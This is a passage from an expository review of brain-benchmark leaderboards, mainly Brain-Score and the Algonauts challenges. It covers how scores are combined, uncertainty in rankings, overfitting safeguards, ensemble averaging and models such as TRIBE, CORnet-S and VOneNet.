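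*How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) found that, under the later scheme, behavioural scores alone accounted for 95% of the variance in the overall score, and neural scores alone for 33%. (The two overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.) The two best models overall ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural score, so the top of the table was a poor guide to which networks had the most brain-like activity.

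Ahlert and colleagues tried two other ways of combining the scores. The first rescales every benchmark to have the same average and spread before averaging. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.92 with the original, but a model's score can change whenever somebody submits another model. The second ranks the models on each benchmark and averages the ranks, which ignores how large the differences between scores are. That ranking correlated with the original at only 0.47.

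The benchmarks rank models differently, so no formula can settle the overall ranking. Across 80 models with complete scores, the average correlation between pairs of measures was 0.198. Some of this variation probably comes from noise or poor tests, but some may be real, since a network could resemble V1 closely and IT hardly at all. In that case the separate scores, which the website also shows, are more informative than the average.

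### How firm the ranks are

Ranks can also depend on chance, because each test uses a limited number of pictures and people. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, worked out how much this matters for one of Brain-Score's behavioural measures. Error consistency measures whether a network and a person get the same pictures wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

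Suppose a person and a network each get 80% of pictures right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 4%, for an expected agreement of 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. Klein and colleagues prove that, when the two are equally accurate, κ is the share of results one would have to copy from the other to produce this agreement. In this example, the network performs as if it copied half of the person's results and got the other pictures right or wrong independently.

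The measure, κ, takes a lot of data to estimate precisely. In simulations with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, which is roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the study that supplied Brain-Score's data. κ also depends on accuracy. If people get 75% right and a network gets 95%, κ can't exceed 0.27, even if people also make every mistake the network makes.

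On this measure the leading model was a vision transformer trained to match pictures with captions. Any of the top ten could have been second. Klein and colleagues had to simulate the models' answers for this analysis because the platform had stored only the scores. They did have the original answers from the study that supplied the data, and they resampled that study's pictures 10,000 times. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the original ranking (Kendall's τ), so about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. The ranking is therefore useful for telling good models from poor ones, but much less so for comparing models ranked close together. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer and confidence intervals on every score.

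### Four safeguards against overfitting

On a leaderboard, Goodhart's law mostly takes the form that machine-learning researchers call overfitting: a model comes to suit a particular benchmark and does worse on new pictures or new neurons. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested four responses in 2020:

- Limit how often a submitter can get scores, for example to once a week.
- Estimate how well scores would hold up on new data, for example by cross-validation.
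- Keep adding benchmarks.
- Accept that a model which fits enough benchmarks, and also does well on the newest one, may have "overfit" the whole domain, and count that as success.

Limiting submissions reduces the role of luck. Suppose a modeller submits several equally good networks, and chance shifts each score by about 0.01. If the shifts are independent, the best of 4 submissions will on average score 0.010 too high, and the best of 60 will score 0.023 too high. In practice the effect is smaller, because similar networks tested on the same pictures and neurons have similar errors.

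Cross-validation tests the fitted weights on pictures that weren't used to fit them, so it detects a regression that has memorised noise. But every submission is scored on the same pictures, and cross-validation doesn't correct for selection when a modeller tries thirty designs and keeps the one with the highest cross-validated score.

New benchmarks are probably the best safeguard, because nobody can tune a model to data that don't exist yet. How much they help depends on how much they differ from the old ones. Fresh recordings of responses to grey objects on random backgrounds would show whether a model had overfitted to the old neurons, but not whether it could handle films or line drawings.

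I think Schrimpf and colleagues are mostly right in their fourth response, though it sounds like a way to define the problem away. If a model predicts every experiment anyone can devise on object recognition, including ones its builders never saw, calling it overfitted has no practical meaning. They would count such a model as accurate even if nobody understood it, and they compare this to astronomy, where Kepler's empirical laws came more than 80 years before Newton's explanation. But the model must also predict the newest benchmark, because one that fits fifty old benchmarks and fails the fifty-first has overfitted.

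### What machine learning has learned about reused tests

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of reusing the same ImageNet test pictures had made computer-vision results unreliable, as many expected. They collected new test pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing networks on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the networks stayed in nearly the same order. If people had been tuning to the old test, the later networks should have lost more accuracy than the earlier ones, but they did not. The researchers concluded that the new pictures were probably just slightly harder.

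Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle. During a contest, entrants see their scores on one part of the test data, and the organisers use another part for the final ranking. The two sets of scores mostly agreed, even though some entrants submitted many times.

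*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a less reassuring case. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. A few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Publishing the best of 27 noisy scores inflates the result even if nobody tunes anything, and puts competitors who test only one version at a disadvantage.

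The ImageNet result may not carry over to Brain-Score. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, so a modeller needs a great many attempts to gain much by luck. Brain-Score's original behavioural test has 240 pictures, and its tests for V1 and V2 include one with 315 pictures and about a hundred neurons in each area. Lucky results on a few pictures change the score more in a small test. But dozens of small tests are harder to exploit than one, because a change that happens to suit one test will usually not help on the others.

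### A contest for models, then one for tests

The first Brain-Score competition ran for about four months, from late 2021 into 2022, and scored entries on 33 benchmarks. These were the top three on 28 February 2022, as Berrios and Deza report them:

| Entry | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT | Behaviour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of Tricks (Riedel) | 0.568 | 0.360 | 0.481 | 0.514 | 0.652 | 0.515 |
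| CrossViT (Berrios and Deza) | 0.493 | 0.342 | 0.514 | 0.531 | 0.562 | 0.488 |
| Gated Recurrence (Azeglio and colleagues) | 0.509 | 0.303 | 0.482 | 0.467 | 0.554 | 0.463 |

Riedel won mainly on behaviour and V1, while the runners-up did better on V4 and IT. The order of these three would be the same if behaviour had half the weight. With no weight on behaviour, the third-placed entry would fall to fifth.

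Berrios and Deza's result surprised people who thought vision transformers were poor models of the brain. These networks cut a picture into patches and compute how much each patch should draw on the others, which has no obvious counterpart in the visual system. Berrios and Deza took a ready-made transformer that averaged 0.442 on Brain-Score and trained it further on rotated pictures and on pictures with small changes designed to fool it. Either kind of training alone raised the average to about 0.46, and both together raised it to 0.488. The model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 83% to 74%. They chose the rotations partly because of how the pictures in the behavioural benchmark looked, so some of the gain may reflect a better match to that test.

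They reached their best score in four submissions, fewer than any other entrant. By their account, the winner made nearly 60. A limit of one score a week would have allowed about 17, so the organisers evidently didn't impose one. Still, the winner's lead of 0.027 probably didn't come from having more chances to get lucky. That would require chance to shift a typical submission's overall score by about 0.02, which is a lot for an average over 33 benchmarks.

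Brain-Score (2024) invited benchmarks instead of models for its next competition. The organisers offered $10,000 in prizes, split equally between behavioural and neural tests, and accepted entries until 30 June 2024. The winning benchmarks would be those on which the platform's models had the lowest average score. The organisers explained that the 2022 contest had produced models that predicted the existing benchmarks reasonably well, and they now wanted to find out where those models failed.

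This puts the third safeguard into practice and rewards experimenters for work that modellers have little reason to do. But the criterion has a weakness, because models will also score close to zero on recordings that are mostly noise and on tasks that people themselves answer inconsistently. A low score is informative only if the brains or people in the experiment agree well with one another. The organisers would have to check this before awarding a prize, because the average score doesn't show it.

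### The platform's size, and a Stanford alternative

According to its home page, Brain-Score has dozens of neural and behavioural measurements and ranks models by their average over all of them. It had three benchmarks in 2018 and six in 2020. In early 2022 it listed 219 models. By 2024, Ahlert and colleagues counted 51 measures and had data on up to 241 models, though only 95 of these had a score on every measure.

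The leaders have changed too. In the 2024 data, a vision transformer that also uses convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole picture) came first. A ResNeXt, a relative of the ResNets in the 2018 table, came second.

The platform now covers language as well as vision. According to Schrimpf and colleagues' project page at MIT, its language branch compares language models with the human language system, and its plugin design makes it easier for outside researchers to add a dataset, metric, benchmark or model. MIT develops the platform with EPFL, the Swiss university where Schrimpf now has his laboratory.

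*BBScore* (Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari, 2026) presents a Stanford group's alternative, a toolkit with more than 60 ready-made models and several large recent datasets. One dataset contains two monkeys' responses to 22,248 pictures, and others contain fMRI recordings from people watching short films or listening to stories. The user chooses a model, layer, benchmark and metric, then runs one command to get a score. The toolkit can also predict one monkey's recordings from the other's, so that users can compare those predictions with a model's.

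*BBScore*, from neuroailab, runs on the user's own computer and lets the user make the choices that Brain-Score fixes in advance. This helps users check whether a conclusion depends on the metric, but it also makes it easy to find a flattering score. The guide lists 12 metrics that work with BBScore's standard neural benchmarks, and one of the suggested networks has 12 main layers, so a researcher could get up to 144 scores for one network on one dataset. A reader who sees only the best score cannot compare it with anyone else's.

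## How the Algonauts challenges work and what won them

The Algonauts Project holds a contest every two years, unlike Brain-Score, which is always open. The organisers publish brain recordings along with the pictures or films that people were watching. Entrants use these to build an encoding model, which predicts the brain's response to a stimulus. The organisers then publish more pictures or films but keep the brain responses to them secret. Entrants upload their predictions of these responses to a website that scores them and updates a public ranking.

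*The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) gives the rules of the latest edition. Teams had six months to practise on one test, with unlimited submissions. A second test, open for one week at the end, decided the winner, and each team could submit to it at most ten times. Teams could use any model and any training data except recorded responses to the test films. To be considered for a prize, teams had to publish a short report on their method, and the top three also had to release their code.

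Brain-Score runs each submitted network itself, but Algonauts entrants submit predictions, so the scoring program can't check where they came from. A team can average hundreds of models or use a different model for each film, and both tactics raised scores in 2025.

### Four contests on four scales

The organisers have changed the stimuli, the recordings and the scoring each time. In 2019, entrants predicted fMRI and MEG responses to 78 pictures of objects, and the organisers compared the predictions with the recordings by RSA. For the 2021 challenge, ten people watched about 1,100 three-second clips of everyday events in an fMRI scanner. Scores depended on the correlation between predicted and measured responses at each point in the brain.

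The 2023 edition returned to still pictures but had far more data, from eight people who had each seen up to 10,000 photographs. For each point on the surface of visual cortex, the organisers squared the correlation and divided it by the noise ceiling, then took the median over all points. In 2025 they moved to full-length films with sound and dialogue, and scored entries by plain correlation.

The winning score was 70.8 in 2023, on a scale where 100 is the noise ceiling, and 0.2146 in 2025, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. Models hadn't become worse, but three changes would each lower the score of an equally good model. The 2023 score is a percentage of the variance a model could possibly explain, while the 2025 score isn't adjusted for noise. The 2023 data averaged responses to repeated showings of the same picture, while most of the 2025 recordings come from a single viewing.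 The 2025 score also covers the whole cortex, including areas that may hardly respond to a film.

### Nearly 80 hours of film

The 2025 data come from four participants in a Canadian project. In the scanner, they watched six seasons of the sitcom *Friends* (about 55 hours), three feature films and a nature documentary (another 10 hours). Entrants got all of these brain recordings for training. The scanner took a picture of the whole brain every 1.49 seconds. Software divided the cortex into 1,000 parcels and averaged the signal within each, which reduces noise but hides anything smaller than a parcel.

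The practice test was season seven of *Friends*. The deciding test was out-of-distribution, using two hours of film unlike the training material, and the organisers didn't reveal the titles until that phase began. *Stacked Regression using Off-the-shelf, Stimulus-tuned and Fine-tuned Neural Networks* (2025), another entrant's report, dates the phase to 6–13 July and lists five of the six titles: a silent Charlie Chaplin comedy, the animated films *Princess Mononoke* and *World of Tomorrow*, the documentary *Planet Earth* and the children's programme *Passe-partout*. The sixth title was *Pulp Fiction*.

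For each parcel, the scoring program correlates the predicted signal with the measured one across each film. It averages these correlations over the 1,000 parcels, then over the six films, then over the four people, so every film counts equally, whatever its length. The organisers' baseline, a linear fit from ready-made features, scored 0.20 on *Friends* and 0.09 on the new films.

Gifford and colleagues argued that unfamiliar films would separate models that look equally good on familiar ones, and a later experiment supports them. In *MultiFlow*, Bui, Vo and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on these data. The first scored 0.267 on *Friends* and 0.171 on the new films. The second scored slightly higher on *Friends*, at 0.269, but only 0.132 on the new films.

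### How TRIBE works

A group at Meta placed first among 263 teams. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) describes their model, which builds on three existing networks that they left unchanged. The language model Llama 3.2 processes each word of dialogue with the 1,024 words before it. Wav2Vec-Bert processes the soundtrack in one-minute pieces. The video network V-JEPA 2 processes 64 frames from the last four seconds.

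TRIBE samples the activations of all three networks twice a second. It averages groups of neighbouring layers and then compresses each network's activations to 1,024 numbers, so 3,072 numbers describe each half-second of film.

Next, a transformer processes about two and a half minutes of film at once, computing how much each moment should draw on every other moment. The long window helps because of the delay in blood flow, and because what a scene means can depend on what happened a minute earlier. Finally, a separate linear layer for each person turns the transformer's output into predictions for that person's 1,000 parcels. The transformer trains on all four people's recordings, so it can learn what their brains have in common.

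During training, the researchers randomly blanked out the text, sound or picture, which forced the model to work without any one of them. This probably helped with the silent film.

They also removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. The full model scored 0.31 on recordings held out from training. Training a separate model for each person lowered this to 0.29, and removing the transformer lowered it to 0.23. Video features alone gave 0.25, sound 0.24 and text 0.22, while text and video together gave 0.30. Scores on the contest's test films ranged from 0.26 for *Pulp Fiction* to 0.17 for the Chaplin film.

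d'Ascoli and colleagues estimate that TRIBE's average correlation is 0.54 of the highest possible, and describe this as 54% of the explainable variance. But the share of variance is the square of that figure, so TRIBE explains about 30%.

To save memory, TRIBE averages the video activations over the whole frame, which discards information about where things are. We'd expect this to worsen its predictions for early visual areas, where neurons respond to particular positions. In primary visual cortex, the full model did worse than a version trained only on video, but both versions use the same averaging, so it can't fully explain the difference.

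### Borrowed features and good timing

Scotti and Tripathy (2025), who competed in the fourth-placed team, MedARC, compared the leading entries in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners*. Every top team whose method is public used pretrained networks to extract features from vision, sound and language. The teams differed mainly in how they turned those features into predictions.

| Place | Team | Main components | Score |
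|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meta (TRIBE) | Transformer | 0.2146 |
| 2 | NCG (VIBE) | Two transformers | 0.2096 |
| 3 | SDA | Recurrent networks | 0.2094 |
| 4 | MedARC | Convolution and linear layers | 0.2085 |
| 5 | CVIU-UARK | No report | 0.2055 |
| 6 | University of Chicago | Sequence-to-sequence transformer | 0.1987 |

Scotti and Tripathy conclude that architecture hardly mattered, and their own team's entry is good evidence for this. *Predicting Brain Responses to Natural Movies with Multimodal LLMs* (Torrico Villanueva, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which every step is linear, so each prediction is a weighted sum of features from five existing networks at nearby moments. A single copy of the model took less than two minutes to train and scored 0.203 on the new films, which would have placed sixth.

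Bui and colleagues later retrained three entries as single models, all with the same ten sets of features. MedARC's linear model, the simplest of the three, scored highest on the new films at 0.205, followed by VIBE at 0.197 and TRIBE at 0.171. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to TRIBE because its designers built it around three networks.

The MedARC team's experiments also show that features from one good network can be enough to reach most of the full model's score. With features from all five networks, their model scored 0.304 on a held-out season of *Friends*. With only those from Qwen2.5-Omni, which handles text, pictures and sound together, it scored 0.276, or 91% as much. Leaving out any one of the five networks lowered the score by at most 0.014.

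Timing made a much bigger difference. The model's score fell from 0.304 to 0.200 when it could use only the features from the same moment as each scan. The best window was 67 seconds wide, far longer than the delay in blood flow, so the model presumably also used the wider context of the scene. Restricting the model to features from earlier moments lowered its score by only 0.003.

### How much averaging was worth

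All the top teams averaged the predictions of many models. Meta's team trained 1,000 versions of TRIBE with different random starting points and settings. For each parcel, they gave each version a weight proportional to e^(r/0.3), where r is the version's score for that parcel on held-out recordings.

Scotti and Tripathy think this scheme decided the contest. However, if r is the plain correlation, the weights are nearly equal. A version that scores 0.30 gets only 1.22 (e^0.2) times the weight of one that scores 0.24. Most of the gain probably came from averaging itself rather than from choosing the weights parcel by parcel.

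*MIRAGE* (Gokce, AlKhamissi and Schrimpf, 2026) reports that a single TRIBE model scored 0.196 on the new films. Averaging models therefore added about 0.019, nearly four times TRIBE's lead over the runner-up. Without averaging, TRIBE would have scored lower than a single copy of MedARC's linear model.

Simple statistics explains the gain. Suppose M models each correlate at r with the recordings, and any two models' predictions correlate at c. The average of their predictions rises and falls with the recordings as much as one model's predictions do, but it varies less, because the models' individual errors partly cancel. So

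score of the average = r / √(c + (1 − c)/M)

With r = 0.196, a score of 0.2146 for 1,000 models implies that c is about 0.83. The same formula gives 0.210 for five models and 0.214 for twenty, so the other 980 models added about 0.001. These figures are approximate because real models differ in quality, but the smaller ensembles fit the pattern. MedARC's submission averaged the best five of 49 models for each parcel and scored 0.011 higher than its best single model. Averaging the best twenty gave 0.2117, enough for second place, but the team finished that average after the deadline. The VIBE team's average of twenty models scored 0.2125, better than its submission, but also missed the deadline.

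Those two late entries would have changed the order of second, third and fourth place, so the ranking below TRIBE mostly reflects which teams finished their averaging in time.

The MedARC team also improved its score by using the scoring website, which returned a score for every film and person in each submission. MedARC's usual model averaged 0.175 on the Chaplin film, which has no dialogue, and a version without the language features averaged 0.180. After the contest, the team combined their best past submission for each film and scored 0.2105, compared with 0.2085 for their official entry. The rules allowed this, but Torrico Villanueva and colleagues concede that it partly defeats the aim of finding one model that works on everything.

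### Ideas about the brain

Ideas from neuroscience contributed less to the 2025 scores. The VIBE team tried two ways of building in the typical rise and fall of blood flow after neural activity, but both scored lower than letting their transformer learn the delay itself. The transformer also scored slightly higher when it could use later parts of the film to predict the present response.

The third-placed team, SDA, trained its networks on early sensory areas first and gradually shifted to areas that handle more abstract information. It had the best result for the person whose responses were hardest to predict, and the best score for any single parcel. But its networks differed from the others in many ways, so it's hard to tell whether the training order was responsible. The Chicago team, which came sixth, built a model that used its own predictions of earlier brain states, on the reasonable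 assumption that the brain's response depends on what it was already doing.

Some knowledge of brains did help, though it was fairly basic, such as knowing that blood flow is delayed and that people differ. In MedARC's tests, the score on *Friends* was 0.304 with an output layer for each person and 0.273 with one layer for everyone. The score with the shared layer also suggests that most of what the model could predict was common to all four people.

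The photographs in the 2023 contest came from a memory experiment, in which people had to say whether they had seen each picture before. The winners, Huzheng Yang, James Gee and Jianbo Shi, gave their model information about the pictures each person had seen earlier. A single model with this information scored 66.8, and an average of several scored 70.8. An average without it scored 61.4. The memory information therefore added 9.4 points, and averaging added 4.0. A good idea about what the brain is doing can thus improve a score more than averaging does, but in 2025 nobody had an idea that added as much as averaging.

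### Scores since the contest

The organisers kept both 2025 tests open as permanent leaderboards with unlimited submissions. In May 2026, Gokce and colleagues, including Brain-Score's Martin Schrimpf, improved on TRIBE with a model called MIRAGE. It takes its features from Qwen3-Omni, which processes text, sound and video in one network. It also learns how much to draw on each of that network's 48 layers, whereas TRIBE used fixed groups of layers. The researchers also tested simpler models, which helps to show where the improvement came from.

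| Model | Score on the new films |
|---|---|
| Linear fit, separate text, audio and video networks | 0.104 |
| Linear fit, Qwen3-Omni | 0.134 |
| Transformer, separate networks | 0.174 |
| Transformer, Qwen3-Omni | 0.195 |
| MIRAGE (adds learned choice of layers) | 0.217 |
| Average of 15 MIRAGE models | 0.227 |

Replacing the linear fit with a transformer gave the biggest gain. Since MedARC's linear model reached 0.203, the transformer probably helped more by handling time than by being nonlinear. Better features and the learned choice of layers each added about 0.02, and averaging added 0.01.

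The result for Qwen3-Omni also bears on a disagreement about how to combine the senses. The TRIBE team had argued that an encoding model should learn how to combine them from brain data, because a network such as Qwen might combine sight and sound quite differently from a brain. In MIRAGE's tests, features that the pretrained network had already combined did better. This held across two network families and three sizes, but all the networks that combined the senses belonged to the Qwen-Omni line.

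People's responses to the same scene vary, so in October 2026 Bui and colleagues trained a network, MultiFlow, to generate a range of plausible responses instead of the single best guess that earlier entries predicted. On the new films, one trained model scored 0.198 with one generated response and 0.208 with the average of five. That is a large improvement on the 0.132 that the same architecture scored with an ordinary best-guess objective, although a single MIRAGE model had already done better than MultiFlow.

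On 10 November 2026, the system described in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ranked first of 27 entries on the leaderboard for the new films, with a score of 0.2551. It combines predictions from many borrowed networks and weights them separately for different brain networks. In tests on training films, where the team had the answers, this beat equal weights by 0.006 to 0.011. For the leaderboard entry, the team also used 24 mixing weights, one for each combination of person and film, and chose them using scores the website had returned for earlier submissions.

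Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their result is therefore not a clean test on unseen films. Their lead over the second entry was 0.0018, less than the 0.0020 the MedARC team had gained just by choosing among its old submissions, so a lead this small is almost no evidence of which model is better. The ten-submission limit kept this problem small during the contest, but the permanent leaderboard has no such limit.

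High scores on these films may also not carry over to other uses. *NeuroWorld* (2026) tested TRIBE and MIRAGE as forecasters. The models had no access to upcoming parts of the film, and each prediction fed into the next. Under those conditions, their forecasts were no longer accurate.

### TRIBE's successor

Meta built its next model, TRIBE v2, to predict the brain responses of people who weren't in its training data. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained it on 452 hours of fMRI from 25 people and tested it on 695 others. On most of the recordings, its predictions matched a group's average response better than the responses of a typical member did. In the dataset with the cleanest recordings, its correlation with the average was about 0.4, twice that of the median person.

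This makes sense because one person's recording contains noise and personal quirks that a model's prediction doesn't. The comparison suggests that researchers planning an experiment could try out their stimuli on the model first. The team could also adapt the model to a new person using up to an hour of their recordings, and it then predicted that person's responses two to four times as well as a linear model trained on that person alone.

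They also ran classic experiments on the model. Pictures of faces, places, bodies and written words raised its predicted activity in the areas known to respond to each. But *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) notes that they left out some of the best-established findings, including how early visual areas map positions in the visual field and how auditory cortex maps pitch. The first TRIBE's averaging over the frame would most impair its ability to reproduce the map of positions.

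TRIBE v2 has no proper score on the 2025 leaderboard. Gokce and colleagues got 0.116 with its public version on the new films, but this is a lower bound because they used its output for an average person, without fitting it to the four people in the contest.

### Sensorium and the Neural Latents Benchmark

Sensorium is one of two other public contests that use recordings from individual neurons. It began in 2022, and its entrants predict activity in the visual cortex of mice. The first edition used recordings of more than 28,000 neurons in seven mice looking at natural pictures, and a later one used films. Mice run and look around during the recordings, which changes how their neurons respond. Sensorium therefore had one ranking for models that received only the picture and another for models that also received the mouse's running speed, pupil size and eye movements. Algonauts entrants have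 no such measurements for the test films, so any part of the response that depends on where a viewer was looking is hard to predict.

In the Neural Latents Benchmark, from 2021, entrants receive the spikes of some of the neurons recorded in a monkey's brain and predict the spikes of others recorded at the same time, so they don't need a model of the stimulus. This is possible because neurons in one area tend to vary together, as if a few hidden quantities were driving them, and the benchmark ranks methods for recovering those quantities. TRIBE couldn't enter, since it predicts activity from what a person sees and hears. A method that did well on the benchmark could still be useless for predicting the response to a new film.

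## What researchers built on the shared tests

A shared test helps a field accumulate knowledge when one group builds on another's results. The longest series of results that built on one another began with Brain-Score's comparison of 25 networks in 2018, and most of the later work in that series involved members of the team that built Brain-Score.

### The 70% mark

Schrimpf and colleagues found in 2018 that networks that recognised objects more accurately were also better models of the brain, but only up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. The correlation between accuracy and brain score was 0.92 below that mark, and there was no significant correlation above it. Between the first and fourth versions of the Inception network, for example, accuracy rose from 69.8% to 80.2%, while the average brain score fell slightly, from 0.532 to 0.524.

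Many of the networks below 70% were BaseNets, small networks that the researchers had built and saved at various stages of training. A half-trained network does badly at almost everything, so part of the 0.92 probably reflects how much training each network had received. The best BaseNet labelled only 47.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly, yet it scored 0.592 on IT, close to DenseNet-169's 0.606. It did worse on behaviour, scoring 0.256 against DenseNet-169's 0.378. This suggested that a much simpler network might match the leaders if someone could improve its behavioural score.

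Kubilius and colleagues suggested that training tricks might also explain the missing correlation. Some tricks barely change a network's ImageNet accuracy but make its activations less useful for other tasks, such as predicting neural responses, and engineers had used them on the Inception and NASNet families. So the 2018 data couldn't show whether the correlation disappeared because higher accuracy had stopped helping or because of how engineers had achieved it.

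Schrimpf and colleagues also wrote that they could not yet use Brain-Score to explain why one network beat another or to train a network on the brain data. Later projects tried to do both.

### CORnet-S

Kubilius and colleagues based CORnet-S on the BaseNets and used the Brain-Score average to guide its design. The longest path through its four parts has only 15 layers. The V2 and IT parts run twice and the V4 part runs four times, with each part feeding its output back into itself between passes. This looping, called recurrence, occurs in the brain's visual system but not in most networks that label photographs.

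The researchers tried hundreds of designs. When they varied the features of the final design one at a time, they found that having at least a few steps of recurrence mattered most for the brain score. However, they trained every variant with the same settings, so some may have scored badly only because the settings didn't suit them. They also used the brain score to decide when to stop training. A few more passes through the training images raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.1% to 74.4%, but they kept the earlier version because its brain score was higher.

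CORnet-S took first place on Brain-Score in 2019 with an average of 0.471, and it owed its lead to a new benchmark. Monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex takes longer to identify the object in some pictures than in others, and the benchmark measures whether a network is slow on the same pictures. CORnet-S's timing correlated with the monkeys' at 0.25, while networks without recurrence score zero because they produce their whole output at once.

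| Network | Average of V4, IT and behaviour | Timing | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORnet-S | 0.544 | 0.25 | 0.471 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.549 | 0 | 0.412 |

Timing is fair to test, since any complete model of the brain has to get it right. But the same team designed the network and added the timing benchmark, and DenseNet-169 would still have been ahead on the three older benchmarks.

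Kubilius and colleagues also checked whether good scores carried over to new data. Networks' IT scores correlated at 0.87 with their scores on new monkeys looking at the same pictures, and at 0.57 when the pictures were ordinary photographs. Behavioural scores correlated at 0.85 with scores on 20 new kinds of object. The researchers left CORnet-S out of these correlations, so the results apply only to networks that nobody had tuned to Brain-Score.

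### VOneNet

Existing networks that matched V1 better were also harder to fool with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to a picture that people don't notice but that make a network mislabel it. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues, including Schrimpf and DiCarlo, built on this pattern by creating VOneNet, which replaces the first layer or so of an ordinary network with a fixed model of V1.

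The V1 model begins with filters that respond to stripes of particular widths and angles. Some of its units, like V1's "simple cells", respond only when the stripes are in the right position, and others, like "complex cells", respond wherever the stripes fall within a small region. The model then adds random noise that grows with the response, because real neurons' spike counts vary more when they respond more strongly. Only the layers after this stage learn from labelled pictures. Comparing networks with V1 gave the team the idea, but the filter settings follow measurements of monkey neurons that physiologists had published decades earlier.

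Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira later tested whether the likeness to V1 caused the improvement. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023), they compared two versions of the model without the noise. One drew its filter settings from the monkey measurements, and the other spread them evenly over the same range. On pictures with damage such as random noise and weather effects, the monkey version was 7.85% more accurate, in relative terms, than an ordinary network. The evenly spread version was 8.72% less accurate than the monkey version, so it did about as well as the ordinary network or slightly worse. The monkey version did better than the evenly spread one on all 15 kinds of damage, which is good evidence that the match to real neurons mattered.

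The evidence on adversarial attacks is much weaker. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the original tests used attacks at a sixteenth of the standard strength. They ran VOneNet's public code at full strength, using a small network and a test with ten possible labels:

| Network | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
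| V1 model in front | 59% | 9% |
| Generic wavelet filters and plain noise in front | 56% | 21% |
| Trained on attacked pictures | 58% | 31% |

An ordinary network would score zero under attack, so the V1 model did help, but guessing would score 10%. On a second set of attacks, the V1 model did about as well as the network trained on attacked pictures, and the wavelets did better than both. The wavelet filters come from signal processing and use no monkey data, so copying V1 seems unnecessary for this kind of robustness.

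Other researchers have extended the design. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds a simulation of the processing before V1. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) describes a version that combines several V1 models, each suited to a particular attack or kind of damage.

### Training a network on IT recordings

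By 2023 Dapello and colleagues could do what Schrimpf and colleagues could not in 2018. As DiCarlo told MIT News, they asked a network to solve a standard vision task while making one of its layers as similar as possible to the corresponding neurons. In outline, training reduces the sum

total error = labelling error + λ × mismatch with IT

where λ sets how much the brain data count. They based the mismatch on centred kernel alignment (CKA), which resembles RSA in comparing two sets of responses without fitting weights between them. If X is the table of network activations and Y the table of recordings, both with one row per picture and with each column's average subtracted, then

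CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two tables differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

The project trained CORnet-S on data that included the recordings of Majaj and colleagues. Brain-Score had already relied on both the network and the recordings. According to *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*, the trained network was more resistant to adversarial attacks, and its mistakes were more like people's, even on kinds of objects it had not been trained on.

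Once a network has learned from a set of recordings, a high score on those recordings is no longer evidence that it works like a brain, so the researchers validated it on other recordings. The improvements in robustness and behaviour are even more convincing, because the researchers didn't train the network for either.

### The same method for language

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach from vision to 43 language models, using three previously published sets of brain recordings. Two were fMRI recordings, one of people reading short passages and the other of people listening to stories. The third came from electrodes on the surface of the brain (ECoG) while people read sentences one word at a time. Each model's score was its linear predictivity as a share of the noise ceiling.

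The best model was the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word. It scored close to 100% of the ceiling on the passages and the sentences, and 32% on the stories. But the ceilings were low. They were correlations of 0.32 for the passages and 0.17 for the sentences, so a model that reached them would explain only about 10% and 3% of the variance in the recordings. Maier and colleagues also later found that the extrapolation method used to estimate the ceilings sets them too low, so the scores close to 100% are probably too high.

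Across models, brain scores correlated at 0.44 with skill at predicting the next word, but not with skill at other language tasks, such as judging grammar. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain's language system is also built for prediction. However, an untrained GPT-2 with random weights still averaged about 51%, which fits that account less well. Researchers now dispute whether these scores reflect language processing or something simpler.

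The team took the fitting method from vision research, the recordings from earlier studies and most of the models from a public library. It also released its own code. None of this involved a public ranking, and Brain-Score's language branch came later.

### Six hundred networks

The 2018 comparison used networks that different engineers had trained in different ways. For *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying the design, the number of weights and the number of training pictures, from one picture per category up to the full set. They scored the networks on Brain-Score's public data for V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour, and these scores agreed almost perfectly with the results on the platform's private data.

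They then fitted curves to show how scores change with C, the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations:

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

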